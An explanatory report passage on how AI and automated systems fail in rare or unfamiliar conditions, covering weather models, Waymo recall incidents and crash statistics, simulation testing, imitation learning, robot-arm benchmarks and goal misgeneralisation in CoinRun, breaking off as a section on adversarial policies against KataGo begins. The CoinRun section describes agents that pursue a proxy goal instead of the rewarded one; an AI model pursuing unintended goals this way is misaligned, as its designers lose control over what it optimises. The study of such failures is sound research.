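Forecasters can use both kinds of model together, since AI models are often better at predicting the large-scale weather pattern and physics-based models at predicting peak intensity. Messori and colleagues describe an example from the July 2023 floods in northern China. Researchers supplied a regional physics-based model with the surrounding weather from the AI model Pangu-Weather instead of a conventional global model, and could then usefully forecast 400 mm of rain 8.5 days ahead rather than three.

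Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, combined the two methods to estimate how often extreme heatwaves occur. They trained an AI model on 100 years of weather from PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model that needs little enough computing to run 50,000 times for comparison. On its own, the AI model gave the wrong frequency even for heatwaves that occur about once a decade. Extreme value theory, applied to 400 physics-based runs, gave ranges that included the right answer but were up to four times as wide as those from the combined method.

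In the combined method, the physics-based model simulates 400 summers in parallel. At intervals, the AI model forecasts which are heading for a heatwave. The algorithm copies those simulations, drops those less likely to produce one, and tracks how this changes the odds. The resulting estimates were accurate for heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years. The AI model only had to rank the simulations well enough for the physics-based model to produce an unprecedented heatwave. It did not have to predict that heatwave's temperature correctly. Lancelin and colleagues leave open whether PlaSim's rarest heatwaves resemble real ones.

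## Driverless cars in rare road situations

The situations that cause trouble for driverless cars are mostly odd, unlike record heat, which is an extreme value on a scale forecasters already use. Examples include a city whose traffic lights have all gone dark and a patrol car weaving across a freeway to slow the traffic behind it. Each kind of situation is rare, but there are so many kinds that a large fleet keeps meeting new ones. Text has the same long tail of rare cases.

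Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, carries passengers without a driver in 15 US metropolitan areas. Its more than 4,000 cars make about half a million trips a week. Between December 2025 and November 2026, some of them stalled in a power cut, passed stopped school buses, drove into a flood and entered closed freeway lanes. Waymo described most of these failures in recall filings to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Because Waymo owns the cars, a recall usually means a software update or a limit on where they may drive. The filings are Waymo's own account and give little detail about why the software behaved as it did, but they show that in several cases the car detected the hazard and then responded wrongly.

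### A power cut in San Francisco

In December 2025, a substation fire cut power to more than 137,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dead light as a junction where everyone stops and takes turns, but many of them stopped and stayed where they were. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another delayed the fire crew on its way to the substation. People had to clear about 60 cars from the roads by hand.

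When a situation is unclear, a Waymo stops and sends a request to remote staff, who can tell it how to proceed. This is a sensible precaution for a single car. In a large fleet, as with Zillow's houses, separate problems average out but a shared one does not. Suppose 1,000 cars are on the road and each needs help 1% of the time. If their needs are independent, about ten cars need help at any moment, and a team of 25 will almost always be enough. If the lights go out and half the cars request help, the same team faces 500 requests.

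Testing one car at one dead traffic light would probably not have revealed this, because the shortage was of people to answer the requests.

### School buses and a software update

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo driving around such a bus, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). By 1 December, school districts knew of 20 such incidents in Austin, Texas, and six in Atlanta, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

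According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In a software release dated 20 August 2025, it changed how its cars predicted what other road users were about to do. A car that had stopped or was stopping for a bus could then calculate that it was blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the way.

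So the cars had recognised the buses, and the streets hadn't changed. The existing feature for making way had not caused this behaviour until another part of the software gave it different predictions, which means Waymo had in effect created a distribution shift inside its own system.

School buses are common, but the error was rare enough to slip through a modest test. Waymo linked 12 police citations to it between 25 September and 14 November, and NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about 2 million miles a week. That is roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles, so a trial of the new release over 100,000 miles would have had about a 92% chance of producing none. (The true rate of errors was higher, since police do not cite every case.)

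Waymo updated all affected cars by 17 November. On 1 December another of its cars passed a bus in Austin that had been stopped with its lights flashing for almost a minute while students boarded, according to the school district's police chief, quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025). Waymo still said its cars now did better around school buses than human drivers. Nearly a year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update (Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. Further changes may have solved the problem by then, but the months since March include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

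### A flood that the car detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The water swept it away (Engadget, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*).

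An image classifier that detects an unfamiliar photograph can refuse to label it. A moving car has to do something, and stopping in a fast lane is dangerous too. Suppose that stopping causes 1 unit of expected harm and that driving into deep water causes 1,000. Ignoring the small cost of driving through shallow water, the car should stop whenever the probability of deep water is above

1 / 1,000 = 0.1%.

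A car that estimates a 5% probability of deep water and drives on has failed even if the estimate is correct. Its designers may have set the penalty for entering deep water too low, or given the car no rule for stopping in that situation. Waymo has not published the estimates or penalties its software used, so outsiders can't tell whether the estimate was wrong or the car responded badly to a correct one.

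Waymo recalled 3,791 cars. Its first remedy, on the day of the incident, was to restrict driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads, using weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. Engineers call the conditions in which a system may operate its operational design domain, and narrowing that domain is a way to keep the system in-distribution. This works only if someone can predict where the unfamiliar conditions will occur. In May, Waymo paused its service in Texas and Georgia because cars were entering flooded streets (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). This suggests that the first restrictions were too loose. By October, the company said it had fixed the problem (Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026)).

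### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the incidents to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the signs. For the Bay Area incidents, Waymo leaves both explanations open. A car with the wrong priorities might detect a row of cones correctly and still cross it to avoid something its software ranks as more dangerous.

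Waymo addressed both faults by improving the recognition of construction zones, ranking them above other hazards and making cars slow down when they might be in one. It had paused freeway rides in May, and in June it recalled 3,871 cars. According to the filing, freeway rides resumed on 25 June, though Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) dates this to July.

The problem came back in the autumn. Waymo counted eight cases of its cars in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles running a traffic break on Interstate 280.

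In a traffic break, police drive slowly back and forth across all the lanes with their lights on, so that nobody overtakes while others clear debris or deal with a crash ahead. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he stayed behind the police because it seemed obvious what they wanted. A Waymo in the same situation briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past before an officer blocked it. Waymo has not explained what went wrong. The software may have detected the patrol car but misinterpreted it as a slow vehicle to overtake.

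On 6 November Waymo tightened its restrictions to keep cars away from closed lanes, but on 9 November three more cars drove into lanes closed off by cones. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned driverless Waymos from all state freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On 19 November it filed two recalls, each for 4,488 cars. At the end of the month it still had no permanent remedy for cars entering closed lanes and was relying on the suspension.

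The second recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. In May a Waymo correctly stopped for an officer's signal, but passing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. When the junction ahead cleared, the car drove on without permission and hit another vehicle (Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*). The software had recognised the order but stopped applying it once the officer was out of view. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

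It is hard to tell whether Waymo's freeway driving got worse in the autumn, because the company has not published the monthly freeway mileage needed to calculate an incident rate. It extended its California service area in August and added freeway rides in Austin in September, so its cars were probably driving more freeway miles on less familiar roads. We would expect more incidents from the extra miles alone.

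### The injury-crash record

Waymo claims, based on its own researchers' calculations, that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). NPR reported in December 2025 that analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, but outsiders still rely on Waymo for the number of miles driven. A 2024 study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo found two liability claims for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles, where human drivers would have caused about 26.

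The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile is therefore fairly strong, at least on city streets. Most of the recorded miles were driven there, because Waymo began offering public freeway rides only a year ago. An average over those miles is weak evidence of how safe the cars are on freeways, just as the camera system's score on mostly daytime images was weak evidence of how well it would work at night.

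Nobody was hurt in the 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn, so they don't affect the injury record. The DMV based its ban on the danger to workers behind the cones, who have good reason to expect no traffic, rather than on a count of crashes. A fleet can have a good average safety record and still pose a serious hazard in particular situations, and its average would hardly change until one of these incidents caused a disaster.

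### Koopman's argument about rare hazards

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that driverless cars may stop improving long before they are safe enough. Companies test the cars on the road, fix how they handle each hazard they meet, and then resume testing. This removes common hazards quickly, but if most of the danger comes from a great many rare kinds of hazard, each fix removes almost none of it. Koopman calls this the "heavy tail safety ceiling", though this report would call such a collection of rare hazards a long tail.

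Suppose a car meets a hazard that it can't handle once per 1,000 miles, that there are K equally likely kinds, and that engineers fix each kind perfectly the first time it appears. Any one kind then turns up once per 1,000 × K miles on average. The chance that it has not appeared after m miles, which is also the expected share of the original hazard that remains, is

exp( −m / (1,000 × K) ).

Suppose a driverless car meets a rare hazard once every 1,000 miles on average, all kinds of hazard are equally likely, and engineers fix each kind after the car first meets it. If there are 1,000 kinds, the expected share still unfixed after 10 million miles is exp(−10), or about 0.005%, and the car then meets an unfixed hazard only once in 22 million miles. If there are 100,000 kinds, the share is exp(−0.1), or about 90%, and the car still meets an unfixed hazard every 1,100 miles.

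| Kinds of hazard | Left after 1 million miles | After 10 million | After 100 million | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.005% | almost none | almost none |
| 10,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | almost none |
| 100,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |

The car starts with the same hazard rate in both cases, so counting hazards on early drives can't distinguish them, but counting how often each kind recurs helps. The missing mass is the share of hazards that belong to kinds not yet seen. With 100,000 kinds, about 9,000 of the 10,000 hazards recorded after 10 million miles would be of kinds seen only once.

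Some real hazards are much more common than others, which can make early progress misleading. If half the hazard comes from 1,000 common kinds and half from 100,000 rare ones, 48% of it remains after 10 million miles, nearly all from the rare kinds. Another 90 million miles reduce it only to 30%. A company that extrapolated from its first 10 million miles would expect a much larger drop.

The size of modern fleets weakens the argument. Waymo covered 10 million miles in five weeks when it was driving 2 million miles a week, and it now has more cars. Software can also handle a new hazard if it resembles a known one. A car that stops for any large object in its lane doesn't need separate experience of sofas and fridges. If fixing one kind of hazard also fixed nine similar kinds, 100,000 kinds would behave like 10,000, and 37% of the hazard would remain after 10 million miles instead of 90%.

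Assuming that engineers fix each kind perfectly makes the share left look too small. Waymo updated its software for school buses and for construction zones, and similar incidents followed both times. If each fix has only a 50% chance of working, and engineers try again at every recurrence, the share left in the easy case of 1,000 kinds rises from 0.005% to exp(−5), or 0.7%, about 150 times as much. The problem is partly that it is hard to decide what counts as one kind. The autumn incidents involved lanes closed by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles, and a fix for one kind of closure may not cover the others.

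The model also depends on fixed hazards staying fixed and no new ones appearing. The software release of 20 August 2025 created a hazard that earlier versions didn't have.

### How many miles prove a car safe

A record without any accidents doesn't prove an accident rate of zero, but it does limit how high the rate can be. If accidents occur independently at a rate r per mile, the probability of none in n miles is exp(−rn). Setting this to 5% gives

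r = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n.

By the rule of three, after n miles without an accident, one can be 95% confident that the accident rate is below 3/n per mile. A million accident-free miles are therefore enough to rule out rates above three per million miles at that confidence level, but not lower rates.

Tesla says on its website that its driverless taxis have caused zero injuries since they launched in mid-2025, Texas Public Radio reports. The claim means little without the number of miles driven. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used a rate of about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for US drivers. A fleet would need to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that it was at least as safe as those drivers. Tesla's claim also covers only injuries that its cars caused, rather than all injuries.

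Deaths are much rarer. Kalra and Paddock put the US rate at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated in *Driving to Safety* that matching it would take

3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. To estimate a fleet's death rate to within 20%, if it is similar to the human one, takes about 96 deaths, and therefore 8.8 billion miles.

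In May 2026, the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* cited Waymo data from 170 million driverless miles. Even if there had been no deaths over that distance, the data could not have ruled out a death rate as high as 1.8 per 100 million miles, which is above Kalra and Paddock's average for human drivers. The distance is long enough to compare rates of injury crashes, but deaths are too rare.

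The calculation assumes that the software and the roads stay the same, but both change. Strictly speaking, the count restarts with each release. If a release drives 16 million miles without an accident (2 million a week for eight weeks), engineers can conclude only that its accident rate is below about one per 5.3 million miles. They therefore have to argue that most of the evidence from the old version carries over to the new one, but the school buses are a counterexample.

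Unlike human drivers, the cars also probably do not make mistakes independently of one another. They all run nearly the same software, so if it handles a particular closure wrongly, every car that arrives there may make the same mistake. The seven cars that drove between cones on 18 May may therefore have provided little more information than one or two would have.

The same rule gives a rough idea of how long Waymo would need to prove that it has solved the problem of closed lanes. It had 11 incidents in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, or 0.275 a day. To be 95% confident that the rate has fallen to a tenth of that, it would need

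3 / 0.0275 ≈ 109 days

without an incident, at the same daily freeway mileage and with the same mix of roads. If the incidents come in clusters, it would need longer. Waymo says it is continuing freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel, which is safer than collecting such evidence with empty driver's seats. But the specialists may take over before anyone can tell what the car would have done.

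### Scenario tests

Engineers can stage a rare situation, such as a closed lane, on a track or in a simulator. In this kind of stress test, called a scenario test, they repeat the situation with different speeds, distances and light to learn how often the car fails, which could take years on the road. In 2021 Waymo published simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with its own software in place of one of the drivers.

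Such crashes are a sensible place to start, but human drivers caused them, so a list of them includes plenty of drunk driving and speeding. It is unlikely to include a car that makes way for a parked school bus, because people rarely make that mistake.

Road conditions also combine in too many ways to test them all. Ten conditions, such as rain, traffic and the type of road marking, with five possible values each, give 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, scenarios. Testers must pick a few, and the Waymo incidents suggest that the combination often matters, since stopping for a hand signal worked until traffic blocked the view.

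Estimating overall risk from scenario results also requires knowing how often each scenario occurs. If a car fails in 2% of test runs where a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, and pedestrians do this once per 10,000 miles of driving, the scenario adds one failure per 500,000 miles to the estimate. A situation missing from the list of scenarios adds nothing to the estimate, however dangerous it is.

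### Simulating rare crashes

A simulator can in principle supply the missing miles, but plain simulation is slow for rare events. If a car crashes in one simulated drive out of a million, an estimate that is typically within 10% of the true rate requires about 100 crashes, or about 100 million drives.

Importance sampling needs far fewer drives to reach the same precision because it makes dangerous behaviour more common in the simulator and then corrects for the change. The correction is the importance weighting from the camera example, applied to simulated drives instead of training data.

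Say another driver cuts in sharply in one drive out of 10,000, and a crash follows in 1% of those cases. The crash rate is then one in a million. The engineers make sharp cut-ins happen in half of the simulated drives, so each of those drives gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. In 20,000 drives there are about 10,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. The estimate is

100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = 0.000001,

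or one in a million, from a 5,000th of the drives. The method that Lancelin and colleagues used for heatwaves served the same purpose.

Danger in real traffic seldom depends on a single event. Other drivers act at thousands of moments during a drive, and if the simulator changes the odds at each one, the drive's weight is the product of thousands of ratios. A few drives then get enormous weights and the rest get almost none, so the estimate depends almost entirely on those few.

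Shuo Feng and colleagues found a way around this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023. They trained the surrounding cars, by trial and error, to create dangerous situations for the car under test. Most moments in traffic are harmless and added nothing to this training, so the researchers removed them from the data and kept the critical ones. During testing, the surrounding cars drove normally except at critical moments, which kept the product of ratios manageable. The researchers tested a real car among virtual traffic on tracks in Michigan and reported that the method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

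Later simulators have mostly widened the range of events. TeraSim, which researchers at the University of Michigan introduced in 2025, simulates large traffic networks and searches for unsafe situations that nobody specified in advance. In February 2026 Waymo presented a simulator based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes. Waymo's simulator can simulate sensor data for events such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. These scenes are useful stress tests, but nobody knows how often such events happen, so the results can't be weighted to estimate a crash rate.

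### What a simulator leaves out

Importance sampling can only increase the frequency of events the simulator can produce. If nobody has modelled traffic breaks, they will never appear, however long the simulation runs, and the estimate does not show that they are missing. Suppose the simulated crash rate is one per million drives, give or take 10%. If an unmodelled situation causes another ten crashes per million drives in reality, the true rate is about 11 per million, even though the 10% margin is correct for the simulator.

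The error is milder when a simulator only gets the frequency of events wrong. If sharp cut-ins are twice as common in a new city as in the data used to build the simulator, engineers can correct the estimate by giving those cut-ins more weight, as the camera's makers could for night images.

The simulated people also behave as real people did when the recordings were made. GSMinfo reports that police officers in Austin have learned to knock on the window of an empty Waymo to make it contact support. Recordings from before driverless cars cannot include that habit, and other drivers may also change how they behave around cars that always give way.

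Finally, most simulators model the car but not the rest of the fleet or the staff who support it. A simulation of the San Francisco power cut would have had to include hundreds of cars, the remote staff, the length of their queue and the telephone line on which the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times. Anyone who had thought of a long queue as a road hazard could have simulated all of this. The question of whether a system can prepare for situations that nobody has thought of also applies outside traffic.

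## Robots and game-playing agents outside their training conditions

Other road users cause most of the odd situations a driverless car meets, but a robot can also create unfamiliar situations itself, because each movement changes what its cameras record next. A slightly wrong movement leads to a slightly unfamiliar view, which makes the next movement more likely to be wrong.

### Errors that compound

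The simplest way to train a robot from examples is behaviour cloning. A person performs the task many times while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's actions. Engineers then train a model to predict the action from the readings, much as an image classifier is trained to predict a label from a photograph. This model is called a policy, a rule that gives an action for every observation.

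A test on held-out recordings measures how often the policy differs from the demonstrator, but only in states the demonstrator visited. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that when the policy runs by itself, its total error can grow with the square of the task's length.

Suppose a task has T steps, and each step costs 0 if it goes well and at most 1 if it doesn't. Let εₜ be the probability that the policy errs at step t in the demonstrator's states, and let ε be the average over all steps. Until its first mistake, the robot stays in states that the demonstrator also visited, so the chance that the first mistake happens at step t is at most εₜ. After that, the recordings say nothing about how the policy will behave. In the worst case every remaining step costs 1, which adds up to at most T. So

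extra cost ≤ ε₁ · T + … + ε_T · T = T² · ε.

A robot that makes five decisions a second for 20 seconds takes 100 steps (T = 100). With an error rate of 0.1% on the held-out test, it would be expected to make about 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 bad steps per run, but the upper bound is 10. If the robot had a 0.1% chance of a first mistake at every step and could not recover, it would average 4.9 bad steps over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, nearly four times as many.

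Some problems come very close to the bound. *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* (Janson, 2024) gives an example with three states. The expert moves from the start to a good state and stays there. The learned policy makes all its errors at the start, where it goes to a bad state 10% of the time. Averaged over 100 steps, its error rate is 0.1%. But the expert never visited the bad state, so the policy never learned to leave it and incurs a loss of 1 on each of the other 99 steps. The expected loss is 0.1 × 99 = 9.9.

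### DAgger

More recordings of good driving may not improve a program trained to imitate them. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game, on a track it could fall off. With plain behaviour cloning, the number of falls per lap did not decrease as a human player recorded more laps. The laps were all much alike, and none showed how to get back from the edge. In a Mario game, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them.

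Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects the missing examples. Engineers train a first policy on the expert's recordings and let it run. The expert then labels each state the policy reached with the action they would have taken. The engineers add these examples to the earlier ones, train a new policy on the whole collection, and repeat. After 15 rounds of about one lap each, the kart no longer fell off the track.

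The guarantee behind DAgger uses the error rate in the states that the policy itself reaches. Let ε now stand for that rate, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Imagine the expert driving the whole way, then hand the policy one more step at a time. Each extra step adds at most u times the chance of an error at that step, so

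extra cost ≤ u · T · ε.

If a mistake sets the robot in the example back by at most five steps, it loses at most 5 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.5 steps per run instead of 10. Its error rate will probably be higher than 0.1% in the states it reaches itself, since some of them are awkward, but even at 1% it would lose at most 5 steps. DAgger helps much less when mistakes are irreversible. If one wrong turn ruins the rest of the run, u is about as large as T, and the limit again grows with the square of T.

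DAgger is also unnatural for the expert, who has to say how to steer while the robot is steering. Lecture slides from Stanford describe a variant in which a person watches, takes control when the robot makes a mistake, and shows it how to recover. This is much easier for the person, although in some applications people can't catch mistakes quickly enough.

Quadratic growth is a worst case, and plain cloning can sometimes avoid it. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) assumed that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, that the same policy applies at every step, and that the class of candidate policies includes the expert's. They trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. With a fixed number of demonstrations, the performance gap between the policy and the expert then grows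 only in proportion to the task's length. Their proof limits how far the policy departs from the expert over a whole run instead of at an average step. They add that, without further assumptions, methods that query the expert during training can't improve on this.

The kart's linear controller probably could not have reproduced a human player's steering exactly, so it did not meet these conditions. Robot arms may not meet them either. Their actions are continuous, so a learned joint angle never matches the demonstrator's exactly, and in some systems small deviations can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

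### Robot arms and rearranged tables

Vision-language-action models are neural networks that control a robot arm based on camera images and a written instruction. Developers usually compare them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. The test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except that objects are moved by barely visible amounts. Leading models succeed more than 90% of the time.

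In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made larger changes, one kind at a time. They altered the colour, texture or size of objects, moved them, reworded the instruction, changed the task itself, or changed the background and lighting. They tested OpenVLA, an open model, and π0 and π0.5, both from Physical Intelligence. When they moved the objects or changed the task, success rates fell to nearly zero in most cases. The main exception was π0.5, which still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks with moved objects, where the other two scored 0.

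Their individual trials suggest why. When the researchers replaced the salad dressing with a tin of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on empty air where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd", the arm put the salad dressing in the basket as before. One model could place a bowl on a stove and turn the stove on, but failed when instructed to do both.

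Good scores on reworded instructions are weak evidence that a model uses language, because a model that ignores its instructions would score the same however they were worded. Zhou's team attribute much of the apparent stability to overfitting and conclude that the models had memorised movements. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a follow-up from mostly the same institutions, says more cautiously that such observations alone do not establish memorisation as the cause.

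The drops are too large to be due to chance. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026), which follows the official LIBERO-PRO protocol, bases each score on 200 runs. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 10 percentage points for 200 independent runs. A fall from 90% to 0% far exceeds that margin, but the margin is too wide to rank two models whose scores differ by five points. Since the 200 runs cover only ten tasks, the margin for new tasks is wider.

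"LIBERO-Pro2.0" tested 17 policies under 42 kinds of change, 22 made before the robot started and 20 made while it was working, such as moving the basket halfway through. Success on the unchanged tasks ranged from 63.8% to 98.5%. Changes made beforehand lowered each policy's average by 25 to 42 points, and changes made during the run lowered it by 17 to 33. Success on the unchanged tasks did not reliably predict how the policies ranked under changes. FastWAM scored higher than π0.5 on the unchanged tasks (97.8% to 93.3%) but lower when changes were made during the run (70.1% to 73.8%).

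Two changes together could be far worse than either alone. For one pair, π0.5 succeeded 70.0% of the time with one change and 92.5% with the other. If the two had caused failures independently, it would have succeeded about 0.700 × 0.925 = 65% of the time with both, but it succeeded only 12.5% of the time. All five policies tested on this pair scored between 9% and 13%. Scores this similar are suspicious, and the combination may make most of the tasks infeasible. A policy that always succeeded on one of the benchmark's eight test tasks and always failed on the rest would score 12.5%.

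Making the robot hold still for a while after a disturbance raised success by 19 to 28 points for four of five policies, perhaps because some disturbances are temporary, but lowered it by 16 points for the fifth. Replaying the movements from an undisturbed run made all five worse on average.

### Training on failures and corrections

Robots can learn to handle some of these changes from few examples. "LIBERO-Pro2.0" trained π0.5 further on eight tasks, with ten demonstrations per task under changed conditions. On other tasks with the same kinds of change, success rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. About two thirds of that gain came from tasks with an obstacle in the arm's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. With a shifted camera, success reached only 20.8%.

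Those demonstrations showed successful runs, but in *Failing Forward*, Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026) also used failures. They let π0.5 attempt tasks, collected the runs that failed, and had a motion planner work out how to complete the task. This is close to DAgger, with the planner as the expert. They also trained a separate part of the model to produce the kind of movements that had led to failure, and used it during operation to steer the arm away from such movements. The table gives success rates on three simulated tasks with unfamiliar objects or cluttered tabletops.

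| Task | Trained on successes only | Corrected failures added | Steering away from failures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cylinder | 14.7% | 53.3% | 62.7% |
| Stack cubes amid clutter | 16.0% | 41.3% | 48.0% |
| Sort fruit | 10.7% | 54.7% | 64.0% |

The corrected failures account for about four fifths of each gain. Each figure comes from 75 runs, so the remaining 7 to 9 points are within the margin of error on any single task, although they are a gain on all three. In 50 trials with a real arm picking up a yellow cube, steering away from failures raised success from 50% to 92%. On the standard LIBERO tasks, Zheng and colleagues' method raised π0.5's average from 96.9% to 98.4%. They did not test it on LIBERO-PRO, so nobody knows how much it would reduce the collapse seen there.

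### The coin at the end of the level

Agents trained by reinforcement learning try actions instead of copying anyone, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Because training includes the situations their own mistakes lead to, the agents can learn to recover from them. They can still learn the wrong thing if some aspect of the training environment never varies.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test agents on levels they had not trained on. A program generates each level, with its own obstacles and enemies, so researchers can always make new ones. The character starts on the far left, the coin is on the far right, and the agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin.

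In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on video game levels where the coin was always at the end, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the gaps, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent's abilities carry over to a new situation but its behaviour serves a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

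The reward was correct, but in training "get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward, so nothing in the training levels favoured the intended goal. The same ambiguity lets a medical model learn a shortcut. The levels varied enormously in layout, which taught the agent to get past obstacles, but the coin's position never varied, so the agent could not learn from them that the coin was the goal.

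When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin much more reliably, and more randomisation helped further. An agent that ignores the coin still bumps into it about 55% of the time, so with 2% random levels it would lose only about 2% × 45% = 0.9% of the reward. But going for the coin loses nothing in the other 98% of levels, so there is no trade-off like the one with the hospital marker, and even a small penalty can be enough to change what the agent learns.

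Later work has mostly confirmed the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading coins over the last 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. A little variation helped less in a maze game that Langosco's group also tried, where the reward was a piece of cheese. The agent kept using the top right corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

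*CoinRun* (2023) tested whether an agent trained the standard way responds to the coin at all. When the coin was placed at random, the agent collected it in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent, included to measure how often a character picks up the coin in passing, collected it in 55.50%. The researchers thought the difference could come from the trained agent being better at staying alive.

### Wrong goal or no ability

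Langosco and colleagues distinguished two ways an agent could fail to get the coin. They recorded a capability failure if it died or got stuck, and goal misgeneralisation if it reached the end of the level without the coin.

They also proposed a formal test that compares two probabilities. The first is how probable the agent's path would be if it were heading for a goal, averaged over many possible goals. The second is how probable the path would be if the agent were following some fixed rule of movement with no goal. If the first is higher and the reward is low, the agent has misgeneralised its goal. In a small grid world, they moved the target, and an agent that reliably went to the old location had a probability of more than 99.9% of being goal-directed. Another agent had memorised a single route and wandered when it started elsewhere, and its probability was about 7%. The calculation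 soon becomes intractable in larger environments, and the result depends on which goals the researchers consider.

Even in CoinRun, the learned goal is hard to identify. The coin had always been next to a wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall. The researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The agent also had a second network, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides training. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there, so the two parts of the agent had learned different substitutes for the coin.

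Other agents also learned substitutes for the intended goal. In one game, keys open chests and only chests earn a reward. An agent trained where keys were scarce went out of its way to collect every key when keys were plentiful, even though half of them were useless. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Its training had not specified whether colour or shape mattered, so it is debatable whether this was a mistake.

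Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can reach worse states than an incompetent one. That is plausible, but their experiments are games in which the worst outcome is a missed coin. The robot arm that closes on empty air is a borderline case of goal misgeneralisation, because it moves smoothly to the wrong place but may only be replaying a movement. One could test this by starting the arm from an unusual position and checking whether it still reaches the old spot.

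### A weak opponent for KataGo

In all these experiments, researchers chose the change by hand. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues instead trained a program to find situations in which the Go program KataGo fails. KataGo plays the board game far better than any human.

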